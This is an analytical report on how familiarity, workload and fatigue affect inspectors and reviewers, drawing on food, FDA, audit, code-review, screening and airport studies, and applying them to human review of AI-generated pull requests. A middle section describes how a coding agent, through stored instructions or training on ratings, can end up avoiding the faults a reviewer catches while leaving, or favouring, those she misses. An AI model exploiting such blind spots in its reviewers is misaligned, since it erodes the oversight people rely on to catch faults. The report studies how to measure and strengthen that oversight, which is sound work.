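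where *N* is 1 on an inspector's first visit to a restaurant and 0 on later visits. If restaurants prepare for the inspector they had last time, a newcomer should find more when she is stricter than her predecessor, and less when she is more lenient. The term with β_gap captures this. If newcomers look harder, the count should jump even when the two inspectors have identical standards, and β_new captures that.

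Mismatched standards had a small effect. A new inspector who was 65 percent stricter than the last one found only 1.9 percent more critical violations than her own strictness would explain. The effect was undetectable for risk factors and reversed for non-critical violations. The jump on a first visit was still 13 to 18 percent. Jin and Lee conclude that fading attention explains roughly half to two thirds of the raw gap.

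However, nobody observed the inspectors at work, so "attention" is just a label for the difference that remains after the controls. Restaurants could still have catered to an inspector's preferences within a broad type of violation. When Jin and Lee checked four common items separately, new inspectors reported more of each, but the gap ranged from 4 to 17 percent. A returning inspector may also notice a violation and choose not to report it, which would be a fall in strictness rather than attention. The records don't show which violations inspectors missed or reported wrongly, so nobody can calculate *d'* from them. New inspectors don't seem to be merely fussy, though, since the gap is largest for critical violations.

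Two other explanations look unlikely. A bad result at one inspection made a change of inspector very slightly less likely at the next, so Florida doesn't seem to have sent new inspectors to its dirtiest restaurants. Estimates based on changes caused by retirements and new hires also showed the gap. Corruption would have had little point, because only 1.6 percent of inspections led to a fine and a separate office set the amount.

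Jin and Lee then simulated rotation by assigning inspectors at random within each district. This would raise the share of first visits from 27 percent to over 80 percent, and inspectors would report 11 to 18 percent more violations. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would increase the count by 12 to 17 times as much as rotation would. The strictest inspector isn't necessarily the most accurate, but the comparison shows that familiarity has a much smaller effect than the differences between individual inspectors.

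### Recalls from medical device plants

Counts of reported violations include only the faults that inspectors found. Product recalls are better evidence of what inspectors missed, because a recall means that a fault got past everyone. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked inspections of plants that make medical devices for the American market to later recalls. The data cover 4,767 inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 recalls over seven years.

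The risk of a later recall was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57 percent higher after the third, than after the first. The inspection result was a good predictor of recalls after the first visit, but became an unreliable one as the same investigator kept returning.

The figure for third visits rests on only 171 inspections, compared with 1,285 for second visits. But the result remained when Ball and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between investigators, so it isn't just that weaker investigators made more return visits. Once they controlled for other features of the plants, recent recalls didn't predict how often an investigator had been there before, which counts against the idea that the FDA kept sending the same people back to troubled plants.

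It is less clear what the investigators did differently. The chance that an inspection ended in official action, the most severe outcome, did not detectably change as an investigator returned. If the plants had been getting worse and the investigators had stayed equally alert, official action should have become more common. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an 18 percent fall or a 27 percent rise in the odds of official action with each visit.

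Recall risk was about 22 percent higher with each extra consecutive visit by the same investigator, but about 40 percent lower when an investigator returned after someone else had inspected the plant. If knowing a plant made people worse at inspecting it, both kinds of return should have raised the risk. Perhaps knowing the plant helps as long as something interrupts the routine. However, there were only 423 returns after another investigator's inspection, and the reduction is so large that those plants may have differed in some other way.

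The researchers also estimated what would happen if no investigator inspected the same plant twice. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from INFORMS, the association that publishes the journal, reports that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. It would add $800,000 in travel costs, or $8,000 per recall avoided.

A rough calculation gives a smaller benefit, about 8 percent fewer recalls. A third of the inspections were return visits, mostly second visits. The calculation assumes that recalls would be equally common after every inspection if familiarity had no effect, and that familiarity adds 21 percent after second visits and 57 percent after all later ones. To reach 20 percent, recalls would have to cluster after return visits, or the risk would have to keep climbing steeply after the third visit. Clustering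 is plausible, because investigators had more previous visits to plants with many past recalls. Both calculations assume that familiarity causes the extra recalls.

### When the producer gets to know the inspector

The plants may have caused some of those recalls by changing their own behaviour. Siemsen suggests in the INFORMS release that familiarity between a plant's managers and a returning investigator may allow the plant to relax its standards. The plant could then have more faults after an inspection even if the investigator was as careful as ever.

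The recall data don't show whether the investigator or the plant has become lax. Either could explain the difference between consecutive and interrupted visits, since a plant that sees a different investigator each time can't predict what the next one will check. A rest or a reminder may help a reviewer whose attention has faded, but it won't help much if the producer has learned what she checks, because she will look carefully in the places the producer has prepared for her. A different reviewer could help in both cases.

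Unlike a plant, a model doesn't save money by cutting corners. Using a model also doesn't by itself change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an agent with no memory of earlier sessions can't learn from them that a particular reviewer never opens the test files. A reviewer's habits could still shape the work she receives in at least two ways.

One way a coding agent can adapt to its reviewer is through stored instructions. Coding agents can read a file of standing instructions or keep notes between sessions, and teams use these to record what reviewers complain about. Suppose a batch of work contains ten faults of the kinds a reviewer looks for and five of kinds she never notices. She catches ten of the 15, or 67 percent. The team then adds her usual complaints to the instructions, and the agent stops making eight of the ten faults she caught. She now catches two of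 the remaining seven, or 29 percent.

The reviewer's detection rate has collapsed, although she reads as carefully as before, because the agent now makes far fewer of the faults she catches. This has done no harm yet, since five faults get through in both cases. But she now sees almost no faults, so she may conclude that the agent has become reliable in general and start to skim.

The other way is through training. Developers use people's ratings of outputs to train later models, and these ratings reward whatever the rater approved, including faults she overlooked. Training can therefore remove the faults that people notice while leaving the ones they don't, or even favour faults that look convincing. Because this adapts the model to raters as a group, replacing one reviewer with another would help only if the new one checks things that the others don't. If a team has instead built its instructions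 around one person's complaints, a fresh reviewer with different habits should help.

### Auditors in factories

Factories also change between visits, and Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) tried to allow for this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. They analysed 16,795 audits, all by one auditing company, of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that supply products such as clothing, electronics and toys. Large brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages.

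Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations (*p* = 0.03), or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The researchers compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had, because auditors reported fewer violations with each successive audit. They reported about 0.9 fewer in the second audit than in the first, and about 2.8 fewer in the fourth. The factories may have fixed their problems or learned to hide them.

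The auditing company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the better factories. But the adjustment covers only a factory's response to audits in general, and its staff might still relax when they recognise the auditor.

The effect is much smaller than in Florida, probably partly because most of the audits had at least two auditors, so a familiar one often worked beside someone new. Another likely reason is that the measure counts as familiar anyone who had taken part in any earlier audit in the data, even if a different team had visited since. Managers at auditing companies told the researchers that sending the same person back can make an audit quicker and therefore cheaper. If familiar auditors spent less time in the factory, that alone could explain some of the missing violations.

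General experience had the opposite effect from experience with the particular factory. Teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had been with the company longer, although each extra year added less, and every additional training course added about 0.14 violations. In Florida, however, inspectors in their first 30 inspections reported 18 to 27 percent more violations than other inspectors. Beginners may apply the rules more literally, and their extra reports may or may not be useful.

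Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand. This was twice the difference that a returning auditor made.

### Compulsory rotation in financial auditing

The law often requires financial auditors to rotate off a company's audit after a set number of years. In the United States, rules made under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require the lead partner, the senior accountant responsible for the audit, to step down from a listed company's audit after five years. Many other countries have similar limits for partners. Far fewer require the company to change its whole audit firm, but the European Union does, normally after ten years with some extensions.

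Supporters of rotating audit partners argue that a long relationship makes auditors too trusting or too friendly, while critics argue that a new partner has to learn how the company makes its money and which figures in its accounts depend on doubtful estimates. An American study, *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found lower-quality financial reporting in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. The drop was more common among larger clients. For partners at the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, the problems were mostly in the first year, but at smaller firms they lasted at least three years.

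A later American study of the years just before and after compulsory changes of audit partner found no improvement in the first year or two, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor (2020). In Taiwan, where a five-year limit for partners took effect in 2004, Chi, Huang and colleagues (2009) found no consistent evidence that rotation improved audits.

The best evidence in favour of rotation comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. These measure faults caught more directly than the quality of the published accounts does. Chinese audit reports also name the partners, so the researchers could see when a rotation happened. CUHK Business School notes that this is impossible in most countries.

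Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as we would expect if fresh eyes catch more errors. More surprisingly, they were also more frequent in the old partner's final year, when she had known the client longest. She could still find errors, and she seems to have found more of them when she knew that a colleague would soon go through the same accounts. If so, long familiarity leads reviewers to miss errors partly because they try less hard, and expecting a second reader can make them try harder again.

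ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports that the researchers found no sign that the new partner had undone some of the old one's corrections, as would have happened if the two had only disagreed about how to treat certain items. A partner could still have become stricter without getting better at telling real errors from acceptable choices.

The extra care in the final year also complicates the American comparison. If departing partners in the United States make a similar last effort, their final two years are an unusually high standard, and a new partner could look weak while doing as well as the old partner did in an ordinary year. Comparing the new partner with the old partner's middle years would be fairer.

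The effects of familiarity may persist after a break. In China, an audit partner who has rotated off a client may return after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger adjustments shortly before the two years ended, and that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. At medical device plants, by contrast, investigators who returned after a colleague's visit had the best results. The difference may arise because a company has some influence over who audits it, while a plant can't choose its FDA investigator.

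Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, examined 128 empirical studies and concluded that it is still hard to say whether rotation improves audits. The answer depends on the research question, the method, the local rules and whether the partner or the whole firm changed. Audit quality was the most studied outcome, and there was little evidence on how rotation affects auditors' independence or their relationship with clients.

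The results may also depend on how much a newcomer has to learn. A restaurant inspector uses the same 55-item list in every kitchen, so she can be thorough on her first day. A new audit partner may need a year or more to understand a large company. An engineer is more like the inspector when she starts reviewing a different model's changes to a module she already maintains, because she keeps most of the knowledge she needs. If she moves to a module she has never seen, she is more like the new audit partner, and her first reviews may be worse than her predecessor's.

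## How much can one person review before faults slip through?

A reviewer who has spent months on one model's work often has a long queue too, because colleagues send requests to whoever knows the code best and AI tools keep increasing the amount of code to read. If she misses more faults than a newcomer would, the cause may be the queue rather than her familiarity with the model. The remedy would be a shorter queue in the first case and a move to another model's pull requests in the second.

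A reviewer's load can mean the size of a single change, the number of changes waiting for them, or the length of a review session. The best-known limits are on size and time, and surprisingly little evidence supports them.

### Where the 400-line limit comes from

The usual advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Atlassian, which sells software to developers, repeats the line limit and credits Cisco with discovering it. The numbers come from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. SmartBear, which sells code review software, analysed the data and published the results.

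For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing product, before it entered the code base. They used SmartBear's own tool, Code Collaborator, which recorded the size of each change, the time people spent on it and the defects they logged. SmartBear's summary for the trade site CM Crossroads reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average of 1,280 lines per review is three times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous changes could have raised it by much of that amount.

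In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley, who went through SmartBear's full chapter on the study, reports that it counted as a defect any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. By that definition, renaming a variable counts as much as fixing a crash. SmartBear's analysts didn't fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. Reviewers had found no defects in 61 percent of these reviews, and between 10 and 130 per thousand lines of code in the rest.

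Defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines of code, was much lower in changes of more than 200 lines. It was above average when reviewers read fewer than 400 lines an hour, and below average in 87 percent of cases when they read more than 450.

But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. A low density of reported defects in a large change could mean that reviewers missed a lot, or that large changes contain more routine code, which has fewer defects. Even if reviewers did miss more, size may not be the reason. SmartBear also reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour regardless of the size of the change. At that rate, a reviewer who spends an hour on each change will find 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and about 19 in an 800-line one, because she spends a quarter as much time on each line. If she spent four hours on the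 larger change at the same rate, the densities would be equal. So the data support giving a change enough time more clearly than they support limiting its size.

The evidence for the time limit is weaker still. In the CM Crossroads summary, SmartBear argues that if people shouldn't review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then they shouldn't review for more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because those two limits mean that a 400-line change needs *at least* an hour. Someone who reads it at 200 lines an hour will take two hours and break neither limit. SmartBear adds that many other studies support the conclusion, but names none in the summary. In the full chapter, as Conley quotes it, SmartBear states that detection rates "plummet" after 90 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter's other claim that the hourly rate is constant across all reviews.

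SmartBear's commercial interest matters most for its claim that quick reviews with a tool like its own find as many bugs as formal inspections in less than a fifth of the time. Nobody formally inspected the MeetingPlace code for comparison. The line limits don't obviously help to sell software, but SmartBear has since presented them with more certainty than the study supports. In *Best Practices for Code Review*, which ends by offering a free trial, SmartBear says that a review within the limits should find 70 to 90 percent of the defects. The analysts would have needed a count of the defects that reviewers missed to know that.

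Later work supports smaller changes but not these particular numbers. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that review comments became noticeably less useful only when a change included about 20 files or more. Chromium browser developers advise each other to keep changes under 500 lines, including tests, partly because large changes tire reviewers. In data from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewers more often missed bugs in larger changes, but larger changes also have more room for bugs.

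### Long queues and long experience at Mozilla

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) is more useful on queues because it measured each reviewer's queue and experience together. It analysed 28,127 reviews of changes that entered Mozilla's main repository in 2013.

To find reviews that had missed a bug, the researchers used a method called SZZ. It starts from a bug fix, takes the lines that the fix removed or replaced, and finds the earlier change that last touched those lines. If that change was already in the repository when someone reported the bug, SZZ marks it as the cause, and the researchers counted its review as having missed the bug.

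By this measure, 54 percent of reviews missed at least one bug. The true figure is probably lower. Mozilla tracks feature requests in the same system as bugs, and the researchers had to treat them all as bugs, so a sound change that someone later rewrote to add a feature could count as faulty. When they checked 429 of the changes SZZ flagged, 9 percent were false alarms involving only formatting, comments or blank lines. However, SZZ can't detect bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which lowers the figure.

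After allowing for the size of the change and several other features, the researchers found that reviewers were more likely to miss a bug when they had more review requests waiting, and less likely when they had completed more reviews at Mozilla. Both links held across Mozilla as a whole and in each of its three largest modules.

For Mozilla as a whole, the coefficients were 0.017 for the queue and −0.013 for experience, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a veteran's 400 completed reviews make her 4.7 percentage points less likely to miss a bug than a newcomer with ten. But if she has 20 requests waiting and the newcomer has two, her longer queue raises her chance of missing one by 3.3 points. Someone who compared the two without looking at their queues would see a gap of only 1.4 points and conclude that experience hardly matters.

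The same mistake would be more serious in a study of AI review. If exposure to a model makes reviewers slightly worse while their queues also lengthen, a study that ignores queue length will attribute the effects of both to exposure. It could even report harm from exposure where there is none.

The Mozilla coefficients are too rough for planning workloads. The models explain only 12 to 17 percent of the variation in which reviews missed bugs. Increasing the size of a code change from the median of 34 lines to 340 adds about 23 percentage points to the chance of a missed bug, far more than any plausible queue would add. Reviewers with long queues may also receive harder changes, and the number of open requests only approximates how busy someone is. "Experience" counts every review a person had done at Mozilla, for any author, so it reflects skill and familiarity with the material more than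 familiarity with any one author's work. Still, the results are a reason to check an experienced reviewer's workload before treating her misses as a sign of staleness.

### A company that tripled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written.

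The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled the increase mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

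These percentages are shares of a much larger total than before, so they don't by themselves show that reviewers lost interest. The table converts them into counts, starting from 100 pull requests and assuming that the percentages and the growth figures cover the same months.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 | Change per reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.1 times as many |
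| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 1.9 times as many |
| None | 11 | 99 | |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 2.1 times as many |

Each person commented on slightly more pull requests than before and approved about twice as many without comment. The company's monthly records show a similar pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed limit on how much careful reviewing they could do. Pull requests beyond that limit were approved without comment or got no human review.

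That looks more like overload than habituation. If reviewers had grown used to AI code, the number of reviews with comments should have fallen, but it didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because exposure to AI code and the queues grew in the same months. Automated reviewers may also have made the obvious comments first, leaving people less to add. And an approval without comments doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

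Without a count of these reviewers' pull requests, an observer would have seen silent approvals rise with experience and could easily have attributed the rise to familiarity. Familiarity may also not be the reason for the falling comment counts that Yu and colleagues found among repeat reviewers on GitHub.

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the AI-written ones were no less likely to have a human reviewer, received about 9 percent more human comments, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. So reviewers don't seem to have read AI code less carefully than their colleagues' code. The comparison wasn't randomized, however, and engineers may give AI a different kind of work.

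A limit on the size of each change would have done little here, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, still far below SmartBear's 200. The problem was the number of pull requests. Although a smaller share of them got a substantive review, those that did were completed no faster. In 2026, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more from first commit to completion, compared with about 63 hours before the growth began. Waiting times across the company improved in early 2026 only because more pull requests skipped substantive review.

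### Why the revert rate stayed flat

None of this showed up in the company's figures for faults. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and it didn't rise among developers after they took up AI.

He and colleagues also checked whether pull request authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were busier in general and didn't seem to be spending more of their effort on repairs.

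These results are good evidence that thinner review didn't let through many more faults of the kind that break a product within days. If it had, engineers would have had to undo or repair more changes. He and colleagues conclude roughly the same, that quality did not drop suddenly, but they say they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

The results are much less informative about whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults. Suppose that ten of every 100 pull requests are faulty and reviewers catch six, so four get through. The company then adds an automated reviewer that catches six of the ten before a person looks. If people now approve everything they see, four still get through. The revert rate stays the same, even though human reviewers have gone from catching 60 percent of the faults that reach them to catching none.

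Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses faults that take months to surface, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet or code that has become hard to maintain. The comparison of follow-up fixes uses AI-written and other pull requests merged in the same month. If review had worsened for both groups, both would have needed more fixes and the difference could have stayed at zero.

With three times as many pull requests and the same share going wrong, the company has three times as many faulty changes to deal with.

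### Does attention run out after half an hour?

Reviewers with long queues are tempted to work in long sittings. The idea that attention fades within a sitting dates back at least to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after their first 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance fell after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.

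Hundreds of studies have since examined this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Airports now limit how long baggage screeners may watch X-ray images without a break, usually to 20 or 30 minutes. But only four of the studies followed people doing their real jobs, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024).

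The largest test of a remedy is a randomised trial in English breast screening. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) covered 46 centres and 360 readers. Two readers examine every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), in batches of about 35 women. If attention fades and both readers follow the same order, both will be tired when they reach the women at the end of the batch. The researchers therefore had the two readers work in opposite orders for about half of the 37,688 batches, chosen at random, so that each reader started with the women the other saw last.

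Having the two readers examine the cases in opposite orders made no detectable difference to how many cancers they found. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of the 596,642 women in the opposite-order group and 0.87 percent of the 597,505 in the same-order group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from two fewer cancers per 10,000 women in the opposite-order group to four more. At most of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres where the software prevented this.

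Over the course of 40 women in the trial, individual readers went from recalling 6.4 percent for further tests to recalling 4.6 percent, but they found cancers at the same rate throughout. A changing flag rate can therefore be misleading. Someone who saw only the approval rate rise from 93.6 to 95.4 percent in half an hour would have wrongly concluded that the readers had stopped looking properly. The trial can't show that attention never fades, because a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes.

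Readers often work through several batches in a row, so the 2024 paper used the same trial's data to follow them through as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers, that is over two hours. The researchers also included cancers found within three years of screening, which let them count misses. The share of cancers that readers caught did not detectably change, while the share of women they recalled fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In this report's terms, readers became less strict but no worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. They could probably recall fewer women without missing more cancers because they had started out recalling women with only the slightest signs.

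The lack of a detectable change does not rule out some decline after many women have been reviewed. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five further women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, that interval ranges from odds about a fifth lower to odds 3 percent higher. Over the first 60 women, the largest drop within the interval is about 7 percent.

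A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find a small decline in cancer detection. Over their first 100 cases, they found about 5 percent fewer cancers and made about 19 percent fewer false recalls. The study had no record of missed cancers. Part of the decline could come from the order of the work, because the radiologists may have put off the difficult cases. They may also have become less ready to recall women, as in England, and this may have reduced detection more in Norway because readers there were already less ready to recall women.

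Pace seems to matter at least as much as session length. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport screeners who checked real baggage with images of simulated threats mixed in. Screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks caught as many threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection declined over time when the workload was high.

A pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer has decided, like a mammogram and unlike the signals on Mackworth's clock. She can usually take as long as she likes and stop when she is tired, so a fixed limit of 60 minutes is hard to defend. An engineer who is halfway through understanding a difficult change may lose more from the interruption than she gains from the rest. A sensible rule would let her choose her own breaks and keep the queue short enough that she doesn't have to hurry.

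But the researchers warn against assuming that the result holds for other kinds of work. English screening readers examine at least 5,000 women a year, take regular tests and get audits of the cancers they missed, while most people who review code have nothing comparable.

Requests for permission to run a command are more like the clock, because the agent decides when they arrive, they interrupt whatever else the person is doing, and nearly all of them are harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, people who saw the dangerous command late in a session refused it less often. Capping the number of requests per session might help, although the experiment didn't test this.

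## How can a team tell whether its own reviewers are missing more?

Breast-screening services can count many of the cancers their readers missed, because most of those cancers show up within a few years. A team that reviews AI outputs seldom gets such a count, because some faults never surface and people rarely trace the others back to whoever approved them. The team therefore has to produce its own evidence, which it can do by planting known faults, having a second person repeat some reviews, comparing what two reviewers found, or asking people to explain what they approved.

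### Planting known faults

To plant a fault, someone outside the team takes an ordinary pull request from the model, adds an error and sends it to the review queue. If the reviewer approves the change without flagging the error, she has missed it, and the system has to stop the merge. The share of planted faults she flags is her detection rate for faults of that kind.

For decades, airports have tested their screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when she suspects a threat, and learns at once whether it was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The software inserted a fake threat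 into the images of 2.9 percent of bags.

The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners whose hit rate on fake threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real one. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, 79 percent of which they caught. A team can therefore use planted faults to track changes in how well its reviewers catch faults, but it shouldn't expect them to catch the same share of real ones.

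One problem is that some fakes are recognizable as fakes. A projected bomb, for example, may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search for threats in 600 images from a real airport. About one image in six had an alignment problem like this, which made the threat easier to find, but removing the problem from every image would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Easy bags made a much bigger difference, as detection fell by about ten percentage points when the researchers left out the nearly empty ones.

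In code review, a visibly artificial fault could do more damage than that, because it could favour the reviewers who are familiar with the model. They have read hundreds of its outputs and know its style, so they are the most likely to notice a line that somebody else wrote. They would then seem better than fresh reviewers at finding faults, when they had only recognised the planted ones. The best source of planted faults is probably the model's own past mistakes, put back into similar code. Even these are a biased sample, because they include only mistakes that somebody has already found.

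Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted faults. The airport's average hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at their job or had seen the same images too often. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year. A reviewer who remembers old planted faults could keep a steady score while missing more real ones, so no reviewer should see the same planted fault twice.

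Planting faults also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets only helped people find other targets of the same kind. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people searching for two letters looked first at shapes resembling the letter they saw most often among the plants, and didn't look at more shapes overall. A team that plants only missing input checks may therefore make its reviewers better only at spotting missing input checks. Withholding feedback wouldn't solve this, because the benefit seems to come from seeing the target more often.

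The planting rate also has to stay constant, because people flag less readily when targets become rarer. If a team cut its planted faults from 5 percent of pull requests to 2 percent, detection could drop and the team could wrongly blame familiarity.

A team also has to run the tests properly. *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes problems with testing at American airports. Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the projection software, so staff switched it off for long periods. In 2013, nearly 14 percent of airports reported no results. Local staff also ran covert tests with real items. When an outside contractor repeated these at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since airports struggled to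 find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. Keeping tests secret would be at least as hard on a software team, where everyone knows who usually writes what.

### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose a team wants to know whether its detection rate has fallen from 80 to 70 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The number of planted faults it needs in each period is roughly

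$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The bracket measures how much the results would vary by luck. Here it equals 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, so *n* is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

If 3 percent of pull requests contain a planted fault, a team needs about 9,700 reviews in each period to include 290 planted faults. One person who reads 400 pull requests will see 12. If she catches ten of her first 12 and eight of her next 12, her catch rate has fallen from 83 to 67 percent, but the fall could easily be due to chance. Detecting a larger fall takes fewer planted faults, about 80 per period for a fall from 80 to 60 percent and about 36 for a fall to 50 percent.

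Most teams can follow only the group's average, and they should calculate it for the same people in both periods. Otherwise, one strict reviewer leaving could look like a general decline. Scoring individuals takes a long time even at an airport. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is good enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for a person. Reaching 0.8 took 159 fake threats per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most screeners scored so high that their results were hard to tell apart.

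The airport data also lack a false flag rate. The system recorded only how many ordinary bags the screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids. A software team can estimate its false flag rate by having someone check a sample of the flags on outputs without planted faults. With that rate and the share of planted faults caught, the team can tell whether its reviewers have become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones or just less strict.

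### A second reader who can't see the verdict

Blind second review uses no artificial faults. The team takes a random sample of pull requests that an immersed reviewer has already decided and gives them to a fresh reviewer who knows the code equally well. She sees each change as it was first submitted, without the earlier comments or verdict. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person decides whether there was a fault, without knowing which reviewer said what.

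Having a second reader recheck approved outputs finds faults that reviewers missed in real work, but it takes a lot of reading. The reviewer in the earlier example approves 840 of 1,000 outputs, including 30 with faults, so about 3.6 percent of her approvals are mistakes. A second reader who catches 70 percent of these will find about one for every 40 approvals reread. The actual rate is probably lower, because faults that one competent person missed tend to be hard to spot.

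The second reader also has to work under ordinary conditions. Radiologists missed far fewer cancers when they read a special batch of cases than when the same cases came up in their normal work. If the second reader knows she is checking a colleague, she may search harder than she does in her own queue, and the colleague will then seem dulled by familiarity. The repeat reviews should therefore arrive unmarked among her other work. This takes some effort on a code-hosting site, because the original discussion is usually one click away and the merged code is already in the repository.

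Agreement between the two readers is weak evidence that they caught every fault, because they may both have missed the same one. Becker and colleagues describe conflicting results on whether a second reader makes up for the misses that occur when targets are rare.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

A team can estimate how many faults two reviewers both missed with a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some deer, mark them and let them go. If half the deer they catch the next time have marks, they probably marked about half the herd. With reviewers, a fault that one reviewer finds counts as marked, and if the other finds it too, it counts as recaptured.

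Say that A finds 24 faults in a batch of pull requests and B, working separately, finds 20. They have 12 in common. Of the 20 faults B found, A caught 12, so A's detection rate is about 12/20, or 60 percent. If A's 24 faults are 60 percent of the total, the total is 40:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{24 \times 20}{12} = 40$$

B's detection rate is 12/24, or 50 percent, so the 20 faults B found suggest a total of about 40. Together, A and B found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different faults, so both missed about eight.

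These estimates are uncertain, and *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) argues for reporting a range. In this example, a standard approximation puts the total number of faults between 32, the number already found, and about 48, and A's detection rate between 39 and 78 percent. The 20 faults B found serve in effect as 20 planted ones, so by the earlier formula, B would have to find about 380 per period for the team to detect a fall in A's rate from 60 to 50 percent.

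The calculation also assumes that B is no more likely to find the faults A found than the ones A missed. That assumption usually fails, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 faults, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each reviewer independently catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Each finds 24, and they have 18 in common, so the estimated total is 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32. They have found 30 between them, so they seem to have missed two when they have missed ten.

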